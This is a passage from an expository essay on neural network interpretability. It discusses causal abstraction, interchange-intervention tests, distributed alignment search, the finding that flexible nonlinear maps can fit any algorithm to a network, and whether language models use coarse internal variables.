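The algorithm predicts this change. With B₁ taken from the source, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes", even though it was "no" for both original inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, and for this network it is 100%. Lindsey and colleagues ran an informal test of the same kind when they replaced the Texas features with California ones.

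Swapping tests closure better than switching a group off, because closure requires any two states with the same coarse value to be interchangeable. The states (0, 1) and (1, 0) both mean that the first pair differ, and swapping them never changes the answer. However, swapping only uses states that real inputs produce. If someone set h₁ to 200, the network would wrongly answer "no" when the second pair also differ, and no swap would reveal this. Swaps would also miss the failure in the earlier two-input example if the two inputs were equal throughout the data.

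The example also clearly shows closure without self-similarity. The detailed law consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, while the coarse law tests whether B₁ and B₂ are equal, which no single ReLU neuron can compute from them. Causal abstraction does not restrict the form of the coarse law. Greenspan and colleagues see renormalisation as a possible extension of this kind of analysis, which would add a sequence of scales and limits on the error at each scale.

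### Variables spread across neurons

Training rarely gives each variable its own neurons. When researchers trained a network on the puzzle of the two pairs, they could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search for such cases. The method rotates a layer's activation vector into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. It sets aside other coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour in question, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. It then uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until swapping coordinates has the effects that the algorithm predicts.

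The search found perfect matches in networks trained on two tasks, one about whether objects are equal and one about whether one word entails another. The representation of entailment consisted of smaller ones that identified the individual words, but the representation of equality didn't break down into the individual objects. If the supposed entailment variable still contains both words, swapping it also swaps the words, and a later layer could work out the relation from them. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the variable is a coarse unit, because the network may not yet have discarded the detail.

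### Maps that can find any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly simple map from activations to variables, but the general theory allows any reversible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with this freedom and under mild conditions, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between such algorithms. The most important conditions are that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.

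Roughly, this is true because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table if each state identifies its input. The map can work out which value the algorithm would give to B₁ on that input and, after a swap, select a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network does.

A small circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard computes two values directly from the four objects: D₁, whether the first pair match, and D₂, the answer to the whole puzzle. No part of it computes B₂, whether the second pair match. But B₂ is true exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a reversible map can replace D₂ with a comparison of D₁ and D₂ and make the circuit appear to contain B₂.

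Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find such maps in practice. On the puzzle about pairs, rotations worked well in the first layers of a trained network and much worse in the third. Flexible maps built from reversible neural networks worked almost perfectly in every layer. They also achieved more than 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps matched it to untrained models with 100% accuracy. The largest model they tested began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible map with eight layers gave nearly perfect scores from the start of training. The scores of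 rotations followed the model's progress more closely, although they sometimes exceeded its accuracy on the task.

An untrained model has learned nothing about gifts or recipients, so its perfect score must come from the map. This is the clearest known case of a method imposing structure on a network, because the experimenters knew there was none to find. It also shows that intervening on a network does not by itself rule out such artifacts.

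Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. It also stayed at about 50% for one of the proposed algorithms for the puzzle, even with flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute the second result to the limited size of the maps.

### What a good match should predict

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, since the map would in principle let someone control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing relations, they should also manage with arrows that point up or down. A lookup table made from shapes and faces gives no prediction about arrows.

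This reply seems right, and the failure on new names supports it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also point to work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task. There is some reason to prefer linear maps, because later neurons take weighted sums of their inputs and can use such variables directly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained language model that required a nonlinear map. But they expect the appropriate maps to vary between systems and tasks, and don't treat linearity as a rule.

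Researchers can guard against the worst errors by fixing a map before they test it on new kinds of input, and by reporting how well the same kind of map does on an untrained copy of the network. A good score would still not single out one algorithm, since many can fit the same network (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). The score is also an average, so an accuracy of 99% puts no limit on what happens in the remaining 1% of swaps and does not establish separation of scales. The theory is still developing. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), for example, applies it to learned groups of variables.

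### Whether networks use coarse variables themselves

A coarse description could predict a network well and still be useful only to the person who wrote it. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argued that most discussions of emergence in language models omit this distinction. Researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. But in complex systems research, the term requires coarse variables that "screen off" the details, which is a form of closure.

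Krakauer and colleagues set a higher standard for emergent intelligence, which they describe as "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". They consider this unproven in language models. A calculator has efficient methods for many functions but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. They suspect that language models might be similar, with a vast number of separate capabilities and few general ideas connecting them.

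Their argument also helps explain why renormalisation is hard to apply to neural networks. A magnet consists of nearly identical parts that follow a few rules, so its large-scale order has to come from those rules. Training adjusts each weight in a network individually, using data that already contain a lot of order. Impressive behaviour could therefore come from a few coarse variables or from a huge number of special cases, and only evidence from inside the network can distinguish the two.

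The best candidate that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues saw only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to choose moves.

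The evidence for internal use is stronger in some of the language models examined since. Changing the intermediate states in Patel and colleagues' graphs changed the model's output, as did changing the day on Gupta and colleagues' weekday circle. Krakauer and colleagues cite the study that traced "Dallas" to "Austin", but only for the complexity of its graphs. The swap from Texas to California in the same study shows a model using a coarse variable to reach a new answer. "Unproven" is therefore too strong for narrow tasks like these, though still fair for the broad and flexible use that the definition requires.

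A further experiment could test how broadly the model uses a coarse variable. A researcher could find the coordinates that represent the state in questions about capitals, then keep that map fixed and swap the same coordinates in questions about governors, time zones and state law. If the answers change correctly each time, the model relies on one coarse variable for many purposes. If each kind of question needs a new map, the model probably has several narrow mechanisms that people describe with the same word.
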